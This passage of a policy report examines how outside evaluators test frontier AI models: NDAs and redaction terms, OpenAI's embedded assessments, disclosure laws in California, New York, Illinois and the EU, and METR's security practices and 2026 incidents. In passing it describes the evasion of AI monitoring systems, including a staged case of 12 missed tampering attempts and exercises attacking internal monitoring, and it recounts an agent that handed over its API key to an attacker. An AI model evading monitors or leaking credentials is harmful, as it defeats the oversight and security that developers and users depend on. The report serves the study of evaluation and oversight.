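The table obscures some large differences. The survey offered "after company review/possible redaction" as a single option, which could describe anything from a full approval right to the removal of one password. OpenAI chose that option and explained that it required approval. Anthropic's and xAI's entries give no such explanation, so readers cannot tell which of the five terms applied to their evaluators. Google DeepMind's arrangement doesn't fit any of the five, because its evaluators apparently do not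 write a public report. Z.ai's reported terms are the most liberal, but the evaluator it named is a Chinese state body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Permission to publish may mean less if the evaluator has its own reasons not to.

OpenAI has since loosened its terms for at least some evaluators. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit lab that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' inner workings). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information.

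According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI has an open-ended right to request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Transluce can tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will give a complete copy of the report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even in redacted form, although at least one of the models it will study is of that kind. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its users, it will tell the board's committee but cannot tell the public, at least while the model stays internal.

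Apollo Research got somewhat stronger wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's announcement that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its freedom to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. OpenAI's older Supplier wording made the contract's terms confidential, so an evaluator would not have had that freedom.

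Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In the invented case above, an engineer might have mentioned the overnight gap over lunch. The evaluator could publish the "12 of 40", which it measured, but it would have to test the overnight jobs itself or ask the company to confirm the engineer's account. The rule is partly reasonable, because engineers can be wrong and may speak loosely in casual conversation, but it also gives the developer control over facts that only its staff know. Apollo can partly offset this by reporting that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explaining how that weakens Apollo's conclusions.

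### Conditions for working inside a developer

Two months before OpenAI's announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed an open letter about what such arrangements should include. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) came from a group of evaluation organisations, and its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

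1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. Developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings.
2. Developers bring in several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's employees.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Developers limit the scope of NDAs and let evaluators speak to the board promptly and without a filter. They may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
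4. Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions or reasonable methods. This includes protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that evaluators can count on even after bad news.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own highly privileged staff, with exceptions for data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The third condition is in effect a right to redact only listed categories of information, and only for a limited time. Its wording is still open to dispute, since a developer could describe many facts about a model as intellectual property. But the developer would have to claim that the interest was "critical", and the claim would eventually expire.

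Transluce's agreement meets some of these conditions. Transluce has editorial control, is taking no payment beyond the cost of computing and equipment, and has told the public what it agreed to. It can take disputes to the board's safety committee, though it is supposed to try its contact at OpenAI first. The agreement falls short on redaction and access. OpenAI's redaction right is wider than the letter's list, and Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter in a personal capacity, so an evaluator can apparently believe in these conditions and still accept less to get access, which is understandable when the developer can refuse it.

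NPR reports similar criticism from other researchers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

### Depending on the company being judged

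Even without a right to approve a report, a developer can influence it if the evaluator wants to be invited back. The developer chooses who tests its next model, how long they get and what they see, and it often pays them. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says this compensation never depends on the results. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings if they rely on a developer for future work or become close to its staff.

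An evaluator that turns down payment can still have a reason to soften its findings. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their unpaid six-week pilot, which starts in early December 2026, with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing up its findings while it negotiates for the deeper access it wants. Nothing suggests that this will change what Transluce writes, but an evaluator in that position could leave out a paragraph or choose a kinder adjective without being asked, and readers would have no easy way to tell.

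Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the field's own rules don't cover much of this. He criticizes AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Its conflict-of-interest checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but no specific question about staff who have just left the developer or hope to join it. Bak-Coleman points out that one evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and that METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about current employment. Scientific journals usually cover a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

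He also argues that AEF-1 "cannot address future access as a lever shaping current evaluations". He is right about the limit, but a checklist may not be able to fix it. Disclosing a shareholding or a job offer is useful because only some evaluators have one. Every evaluator that needs a developer's permission to do its work would like to get that permission again, so disclosing this would not distinguish one evaluator from another.

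Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI because of it. Mowshowitz passes on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which looks to Mowshowitz much like contract work. Such work can be very useful to OpenAI, but it does not deserve the weight of an independent check.

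This seems to weaken the case for NDAs, because an agreement may give an evaluator more access to evidence while making it more reluctant to report what it finds. How often that happens is unknown, because softened findings are hard to detect. In at least one encouraging case, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* described holes in Anthropic's monitoring in May 2026, and Anthropic still gave METR access to sensitive data about its research that autumn. But METR is probably the best-known evaluator, and dropping it would attract attention. A small firm with one large client might be more cautious about reporting problems, perhaps with good reason.

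Charnock and colleagues suggest some remedies from other industries. Evaluators could take turns, so that nobody gets too comfortable with one developer. They could also wait for a period before joining a company they have assessed or one of its competitors, as bank supervisors, nuclear inspectors and auditors must in the United States. OpenAI includes such cooling-off periods among the protocols for its embedded assessments. Both measures are difficult in a field with so few qualified people. A new team has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning, and the waiting period may deter good candidates from becoming evaluators. A regular schedule of reviews would also help, because a developer that decides each time whether to hold a review may hold one mainly when it expects good news.

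### Safe harbours

An evaluator may also worry that the developer will sue, because testing safeguards involves things that companies normally forbid, such as tricking a model into giving dangerous answers or trying to get past a security system. In a contractual safe harbour, the developer promises not to take legal action over good-faith work within an agreed scope. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluation agreements include one covering both the testing and the reporting of findings through the agreed process.

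The idea of a safe harbour comes from computer security, where many companies promise not to pursue people who look for flaws in their software and report them responsibly. AI researchers have had less protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Their terms of service often prohibited such work, and researchers who broke them risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour.

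Most of those researchers had no contract with the developers and were testing public products. For them, a safe harbour needs to cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, because a researcher who loses an account cannot continue. An evaluator with a contract already has permission to test, so it needs a safe harbour mainly to make clear which actions are protected. In the monitoring example, the agreement might allow the evaluator to stage tampering attempts on certain systems and protect it if an attempt accidentally disrupts real work. It would not protect an evaluator that went into the payroll records. These limits are hard to set in advance because the most interesting findings often come from following something unexpected, and an evaluator may stop if it is unsure whether its next step is covered.

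A safe harbour also does not by itself create a right to publish. If it protects only reporting through the agreed process, and that process requires the developer's approval, an evaluator that publishes the "12 of 40" figure without approval loses its protection. A safe harbour is therefore much more useful to the evaluator when the developer has a narrow right to redact than when it has a right to approve publication.

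It also cannot make a developer renew a contract. The AI Evaluator Forum tries to address this by asking for funding that continues even when an evaluator reports unflattering results. A foundation, a government or a fund that several developers pay into could provide that funding. An evaluator with such backing could afford to lose a client, but it would still need a developer to give it access.

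## Laws that require publication, allow redaction or override secrecy

A developer and an evaluator can agree to keep much secret, but their contract cannot cancel legal duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers of the most capable models to publish some safety information. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy much of its wording. In the European Union, a Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the AI Act.

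| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What the public gets | Who sees more |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force since January 2026 | The developer's safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments | The state's emergency office gets confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York | Starts January 1, 2027 | Much the same | A new state office gets similar summaries |
| Illinois | Starts January 1, 2027, with the framework and yearly audit from 2028 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | The auditor sees unredacted documents |
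| European Union | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Summaries, where they are needed to assess or reduce risk | The EU's AI Office gets the full documents |

### California's conditions for redaction

SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. When such a developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer can publish these summaries in its system card.

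The developer may redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. Commercially sensitive information qualifies only if it is a trade secret. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

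In the hypothetical virus finding at the start of this report, the developer could replace the model's suggestion with "[Removed: a change to a laboratory procedure. Reason: public safety.]" and the training data with "[Removed: type of training data. Reason: trade secret.]" Blacking out the text without an explanation would not normally be enough.

SB 53 requires only summaries, and a developer that leaves an awkward result out of a summary arguably hasn't redacted anything, so it may not have to explain the omission. It doesn't have to publish the evaluator's own report either. The main safeguard is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A developer that called its monitoring of AI agents reliable, knowing the monitoring had missed 12 of 40 tampering attempts, would be taking a legal risk if the failure bore on catastrophic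 risk. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

Nobody routinely checks whether redactions were necessary. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the five-year rule should preserve the evidence, but SB 53 gives no agency a standing right to read the unredacted text. Outsiders may not even know whether a model is covered, because that depends on its training compute, which developers prefer to withhold. The California Legislature seems to have anticipated this problem. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions and, in doing so, to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

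Under SB 53, letting an evaluator test a model does not count as releasing it, so a developer that cancels a release because the tests went badly doesn't have to publish a report on that model. If its staff use the model anyway, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The state may therefore learn about internal models that Transluce cannot write about publicly under its agreement with OpenAI, though from summaries written by the developer.

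Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these reports are exempt from public-records requests, though the state may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027 the public should get a yearly report with anonymised, combined information.

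SB 53 could also conflict with promises developers have made to others. Martinez, in the *American University Business Law Review*, points out that developers often hold other companies' confidential information under NDAs, and that the right to redact covers only published documents. The trade-secret ground for redaction protects only the developer's own secrets, so it doesn't obviously cover an evaluator's unpublished test questions. The conflict may be rare, since a summary can usually describe a test without printing its questions.

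### New York and Illinois

New York's redaction clause is almost identical to California's. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that the governor signed the amended law on March 27, 2026. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) notes that the final law omits the audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts included. But the office that runs the scheme can make rules and may consider further publication requirements, so New York might be able to ask for more than summaries without passing another law.

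Illinois requires each large developer to have an independent auditor judge every year whether it has followed the law's rules on frameworks, public reports and honest statements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says California and New York have no equivalent. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, so Goodfire could not audit Anthropic if Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

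The auditor must get all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may impose confidentiality terms, require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor also checks compliance with the redaction rules, so someone independent will be able to compare the public text with the original and judge whether each removal was necessary. Neither California's law nor New York's assigns anyone to do this.

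The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the auditor's report "with appropriate redactions". It cannot block publication, although a contract with an approval right would have let it do so. But the developer makes the redactions itself, and the law gives the auditor no quick way to dispute them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

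It is less clear how much of the report the state gets to read. The developer must send it the redacted report, and even officials who ask for access get a version "with redactions". Yet the Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so it evidently expected officials to obtain some. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

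The audit has a narrower purpose than most evaluations. An auditor could correctly find that a developer followed its framework even if the framework was too weak to prevent a disaster, so readers will still need evaluators to test what the models can do.

Congress could also replace these state laws. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models. After the midterm elections, Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the patchwork of state laws would probably continue but that a federal standard was possible. Developers preparing for the Illinois audit therefore can't be sure it will take place.

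### The EU regulator's fuller copy

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories write a framework for managing severe risks and a report on each model the Code covers. They give both to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They may redact the model report only where national security law requires it.

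The public gets less, because signatories publish summarised versions only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would undermine safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, which is a looser standard than California's "trade secrets". Unlike California's law, the Code does not require them to explain each removal to readers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also note, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, that the EU requires companies to send their frameworks to a regulator, whereas California requires publication.

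The Code also requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test models, with some exceptions, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. If an evaluator had only a few days with the model, a regulator could receive the complete report and still learn little.

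The regulator's copy can also be incomplete, because signatories include available reports from outside evaluators only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. An NDA might therefore keep a report out, at least at first. But the AI Act lets the Commission demand information from a developer. An NDA that exists for the developer's own benefit would be weak grounds for refusing, because the developer could waive it. The Commission must protect the trade secrets it receives.

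The EU's arrangement is better if the aim is to have someone in authority see the evidence, provided the AI Office has enough skilled staff to read it critically. California's gives more information to researchers and journalists, who may notice things a regulator misses.

### What developers promise in their own frameworks

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. A promise in a framework to release test results can therefore become a legal duty, although these promises usually allow exceptions.

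In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each dangerous ability it tracks, and its reasons for a major release, but it could redact or summarise these where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to publish key information about evaluation and deployment without "sensitive details". In its 2026 policy, it added that, in some circumstances, outside reviewers would read its risk reports with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 framework that it would aim to tell suitable government authorities, with confidentiality protections, if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to the public.

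The outside reviewers in Anthropic's 2026 policy help the public most, because they can say whether the published version is misleading. OpenAI's promise was more specific about what readers would get, but the words "where necessary" left the decision to OpenAI.

The frameworks also make outside testing conditional. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as including external evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI as using third parties "when available and feasible".

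Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the scores measure written commitments rather than what companies do. Still, the researchers found the wording so vague that outsiders would often struggle to tell whether a company had kept a promise. They add that it is still legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

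Penalties for breaking a framework may encourage developers to write vague ones, since it is hard to show that a developer broke a promise to publish "as appropriate". SB 53 partly counters this. A large developer can still weaken a promise, but it must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

### Whistleblowers, courts and regulators

SB 53 forbids contracts that stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of its transparency rules. The law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or colleagues with the power to act, but not leaks to a newspaper. The protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The California Legislature removed contractors from the bill before passing it, so outside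 evaluators are not protected.

Illinois has the same narrow definition. It also amended its general whistleblower law to protect employees who report violations of the new act in good faith. The amendment might stop an audit firm from punishing a junior auditor who reports to the state, but the developer could still hire a different firm the next year.

Some US federal rules protect evaluators more directly. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity under trade-secret law to any individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers people who don't work for the developer. A separate rule forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from telling the Securities and Exchange Commission about a possible breach of securities law, such as misleading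 investors.

Both rules concern violations of law, and building a dangerous model is not itself illegal. But California bans misleading safety statements, so an evaluator who knows that a system card misrepresents a catastrophic risk may now have a violation to report. The evaluator still needs legal advice first, because immunity under trade-secret law doesn't necessarily protect against a claim for breach of contract.

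EU law offers broader protection. Its whistleblower directive covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It can also protect someone who reports a breach publicly, for instance when there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

An NDA does not excuse an evaluator from complying with a valid subpoena, or with a demand from a regulator that has the legal power to make one. Informal requests don't have that force, so an evaluator that wants to help an official may need to ask for a formal order.

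### When an outsider's report reaches a lawsuit

A developer may also have to hand over an evaluator's report to people who are suing it. In the US, the work-product doctrine protects documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation, but a company can easily lose that protection, as the bank Capital One did in a 2020 ruling.

In 2019 Capital One discovered that a hacker had taken data on about 100 million people in the United States. Its lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate and report to them. Customers sued and asked for the report. Capital One argued that the report was protected because lawyers had commissioned it for the litigation.

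The federal court in Virginia disagreed. Before the breach, Capital One was already paying Mandiant to respond to security incidents, and the new agreement called for essentially the same work. The bank had first paid for the new work from a business budget, not a legal one. It had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. The court concluded that Capital One would have needed a very similar report even if nobody had sued, and ordered the bank to hand it over. A district judge upheld the order in June 2020.

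Most AI evaluations would probably fare worse under the same reasoning. A developer commissions them to decide whether a model is safe to release, or because a law requires them, and would want them even without a lawsuit. The Illinois audit is an especially clear case because the developer must obtain it every year and keep the unredacted version. If a model later helped someone cause a disaster, the victims' lawyers would surely ask for that version.

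The court can limit who reads such a document, so producing it in a lawsuit does not necessarily make it public. But the prospect of having to produce it may lead developers to prefer oral briefings to written findings, which would leave their own safety staff with less to use. A company can instead run two investigations, one to fix the problem and one to advise its lawyers. The retailer Target did this after its 2013 data breach, and in 2015 a court protected most of the material from the lawyers' investigation. An AI developer could do the same after an incident, but the other side would probably still be able to obtain the ordinary safety report.

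### Government testers and classified results

Government evaluators can see information that private ones cannot, such as intelligence about who might misuse a model, but their results may also be bound by stricter secrecy rules than any NDA. Classification restricts a document to people with clearance who need to see it, and leaking it can be a crime. In the United States, information about nuclear weapons design can be secret from the moment someone produces it, even if no official has marked it as secret. An evaluator that had signed no agreement could therefore still break the law by publishing a model's answer about weapons design.

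Sometimes the developer cannot read the full results either. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 says that the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks and gave the company only high-level measurements and guidance. Anthropic could use the guidance to improve its safeguards, but it did not publish the results, so readers had to trust both the agency and the company.

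The UK's AI Security Institute publishes some findings and withholds others. In May 2024 it released test results for five leading models but identified them only by colours, so readers could not tell which company had made each one. That year, the institute and its US counterpart also published reports on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI that they had tested before release. In December 2025 the institute published a report on trends across the models it had tested. Because it belongs to a government department, people can request its records under the UK's freedom of information law, but the law has exemptions for national security and commercial interests.

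The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published detailed results on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download those models, so the center could test them without an agreement with the developer. To test an unreleased American model, the center depends on the company's cooperation and has more reason to protect the company's secrets.

The US government has been much less open about its newer testing arrangements. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Some of the tests may well need to be secret, but there seems to be less reason to hide how the government chooses models for testing or what happens when one does badly.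 This secrecy will matter more if Congress adopts the power Stan describes to block models, because a model's release could then depend on tests whose rules the public has not seen.

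## Keeping confidential material safe during the evaluation

The evaluator and the developer still have to make leaks difficult after signing an NDA. The agreement lets the developer sue if the evaluator leaks its secrets, but by then a rival or a criminal may already have them. It also doesn't bind a hacker who breaks into the evaluator's systems. Many leaks are accidents, such as when someone saves a file in the wrong folder or is overheard through a thin wall.

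*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks of giving outsiders access to a model: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, defeat of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists when it should have ended. The study, written for the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, drew on 39 experts. It rates these risks for six kinds of access, from sending a model questions to handling its training data. An evaluator that only sends prompts can't easily take the model's weights, but it can lose its password. Contract terms are one of three types of control in the study, alongside technical measures and working procedures.

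### METR's precautions

METR has an unusual amount of confidential material to protect because it works with competing companies. While working on the *Frontier Risk Report*, it had access to the most capable internal models of all four companies the report covered, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). A careless remark by its staff could reveal to one company what another is about to release.

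In February 2026 METR published an outline of how it handles confidential material. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within METR. The level appears as a prefix on documents and chat channels, so staff don't have to remember it. The most restricted information includes what an unreleased model can do, when METR will test it and which company made it. Only the researchers on that evaluation can send the model prompts or read its answers, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code that their colleagues can't open.

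Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff call the company "playful-panda lab". They use these names even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, so they don't have to keep checking whether a stranger can overhear.

METR gives new staff one-to-one training that includes live mock questioning, so they can practise handling awkward questions with a colleague before a journalist asks them. It also keeps a log of slips and near misses and reviews each one. The log is useful only if people report their own mistakes, which is presumably why METR makes a point of praising staff who handle secrets carefully.

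METR's list of easy mistakes includes putting a sensitive name in a calendar entry that then appears on the screen outside a meeting room. It also includes a less obvious mistake, which is betting on a public prediction market about a subject on which METR may have inside knowledge. The bet can reveal information by moving the market price.

### Why "we don't have access" is a leak

METR also warns staff against confirming that they do *not* have access to something, because this "reveals information by exclusion". Suppose a reporter asks an evaluator whether it is testing new models from four companies. The evaluator truthfully says no about three of them and declines to comment on the fourth. The reporter now knows which company has a model in testing. A reporter can also ask about the same company repeatedly. If the evaluator says no in March and April but declines to comment in May, the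 reporter can guess that testing has begun and that a release may be close.

The only safe policy is to give the same non-answer every time, even when the truth would be harmless. But an evaluator that follows this policy strictly can't deny a false rumour that it has tested a model and found it safe.

METR's rule about commenting on developers follows the same logic. Staff may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or compare published test results. Outside official communications, they should not say that no company has a model with anything close to a certain ability. Coming from someone who may have used several companies' unreleased models, that remark would be evidence rather than just opinion. The public loses something under this rule too, because the people best able to correct wild claims about secret models have to keep quiet.

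### Two security incidents in 2026

METR (2026) later described two occasions on which outsiders attacked its systems.

The first incident came in March, within weeks of the outline's publication. A researcher who had no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud computer, behind a login page. The researcher had built the app largely with AI, and a flaw in it switched off the login without warning, so anyone on the internet could reach the app for several days. An attacker found it, asked one of the agents for its API key (the password that lets software use a company's models), and used the key to run models on METR's account for three weeks. The usage was worth about $600,000, although the models' developer had given METR the credits for free.

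METR missed this for three weeks. It explains that its evaluations use huge volumes of text and often produce spurious errors, so odd readings did not stand out. METR also wasn't paying for the usage, so it had no bill that could have alerted staff, and it could not set a spending limit on the key.

In May someone tipped METR off that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to advanced models. The hackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a bug in the public website where it displays records of its tests, and a visitor could have exploited it to read unpublished data. The database holding that data was supposed to contain only material about non-sensitive models, but it also held some sensitive records by mistake. An independent security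 researcher found the bug and reported it, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug.

| Material | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Keys to public models | One stolen and used for three weeks | No sign of access |
| Unpublished results about public models | No sign of access | Exposed, but apparently not read |
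| Answers from private models, or models' hidden reasoning | No sign of access | Some exposed by mistake, but apparently not read |
| Trade secrets, such as training methods and release dates | No sign of access | No sign of access |

METR's internal barriers limited the damage in March. The researcher had no access to anything sensitive, so the stolen key gave access only to models that anyone can pay to use. In May a barrier failed because somebody had put records outside it, and METR was partly lucky that an honest outsider found the problem first. METR had taken the faulty service down when it first responded to the attack, but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

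METR has since hired a head of security, moved its public websites onto separate systems and added alerts for unusual spending. It calls both incidents near misses. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from METR, which had help from a security consultancy and showed the text to several of the AI companies before publishing. Still, few organisations would volunteer this much, and developers should probably worry more about an evaluator that has never reported an incident.

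### Bringing the evaluator to the material

A developer can also keep its secrets in-house. In the embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues recommend, evaluators work in the developer's offices on laptops that the developer manages. The developer can record what they open, cut off access quickly and check material before it leaves the building. A remote evaluator usually needs login details that work over the internet, so the developer's secrets are only as safe as the evaluator's network. The theft in March shows how such login details can get out.

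Other fields have long let outsiders examine confidential material under controlled conditions. In American patent cases, one side may have to let the other examine its source code. The reviewers read it on a secured computer in a law office and take no copies away, and every inspection is logged. Inspectors from the European Central Bank get a lockable office in the bank they are examining and read-only access to its systems.

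A developer may be willing to show evaluators more if it has tighter control of copies. Evaluators on site can also ask the engineer who built a system how it works, then test the answer. METR said that some of the weaknesses it found at Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's systems. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, a planned two-day visit to OpenAI lasted six days because early drafts of their report had raised new questions. In October 2026, METR reported on a longer exercise in which one person from each group spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

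Evaluators who work on site may still lack deep access. During the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly inspect data from the relevant infrastructure.

A managed laptop keeps files in the building, but evaluators still remember what they saw. Evaluators on site may also overhear conversations about unrelated projects. Charnock and colleagues suggest seating evaluators away from work they don't need to see. They also argue that an evaluator who must wait before joining a competitor could be less of a risk than an employee who can move to one directly. That seems right if the two know similar amounts, but an evaluator who visits several developers in a year knows more of the industry's secrets than most employees do.

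### Who holds the notes

The evaluator's notes are the hardest part of this arrangement, because any confidential material in them could get out if the evaluator can take them away freely. Charnock and colleagues list options that include having lawyers review the notes or placing them in escrow with a third party. They warn that giving the developer too much control over notes and records could undermine the assessment's independence, or at least its credibility.

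In the invented example from earlier, an evaluator found that a monitoring system missed 12 of 40 tampering attempts. Suppose the evaluator kept its notes on the developer's laptop and returned the laptop on the last day. A month later, the developer reads the draft report and says the true figure was 7. The evaluator remembers 12, but only the developer can still look up which attempts were counted. An evaluator that expects this kind of dispute may report only what it can defend from memory.

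If the developer also decides which notes evaluators may take with them, it can in effect redact the report before anyone writes it, and readers will see no sign that anything was removed.

The notes may also contain things that staff said in confidence. If an engineer tells the evaluator that nobody reads the alerts at weekends, and the evaluator types this on a laptop that the engineer's employer monitors, the employer may read it despite the promise of confidentiality.

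Escrow looks like the best of these options for the evidence. The third party could hold a copy that neither side can change and open it if the two sides disagree about a fact. It would need enough security to protect the secrets, and the contract would have to let the evaluator consult the notes while writing. Notes of private conversations probably belong somewhere the developer can't read at all, even if the evaluator must then keep technical details out of them.

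### Hiding the test from the developer

An evaluator that runs its tests on a developer's laptop reveals the tests to the developer. Sending questions to a model over the internet also reveals them, because they arrive on the developer's servers as readable text.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, meaning that each side needs something the other wants to keep private. The developer wants to protect its weights and training methods, while the evaluator wants to protect its test questions, which a leak can spoil. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous in themselves, particularly if a government wrote them using secret knowledge. Even the scoring method can be worth hiding, because a developer that knows exactly how an evaluator measures safety may train its model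 to do well on that measure and little else.

The need to keep test questions secret already limits which tests evaluators can run. ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, has a fully secret version and a "semi-private" one. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators tested OpenAI's o3 model only on the semi-private version, because the secret puzzles would have had to pass through OpenAI's systems.

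Many developers promise not to log the questions, but such a promise is hard to enforce, and even a developer who means to keep it can break it by accident. If questions slip into a later model's training data, the model's score goes up, which looks like progress from outside. Such leaks seem to be common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models.

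### A sealed computer for both sides' secrets

In principle, an evaluator can test a developer's model on a computer that neither of them can look into. The usual tool is a secure enclave, a protected area inside a computer's processor. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip encrypts whatever the enclave holds in memory, so even the company that owns the machine can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software running inside, a step called attestation. Each side can compare this fingerprint with the one the agreed software should produce. If the two match, the enclave is running only that software.

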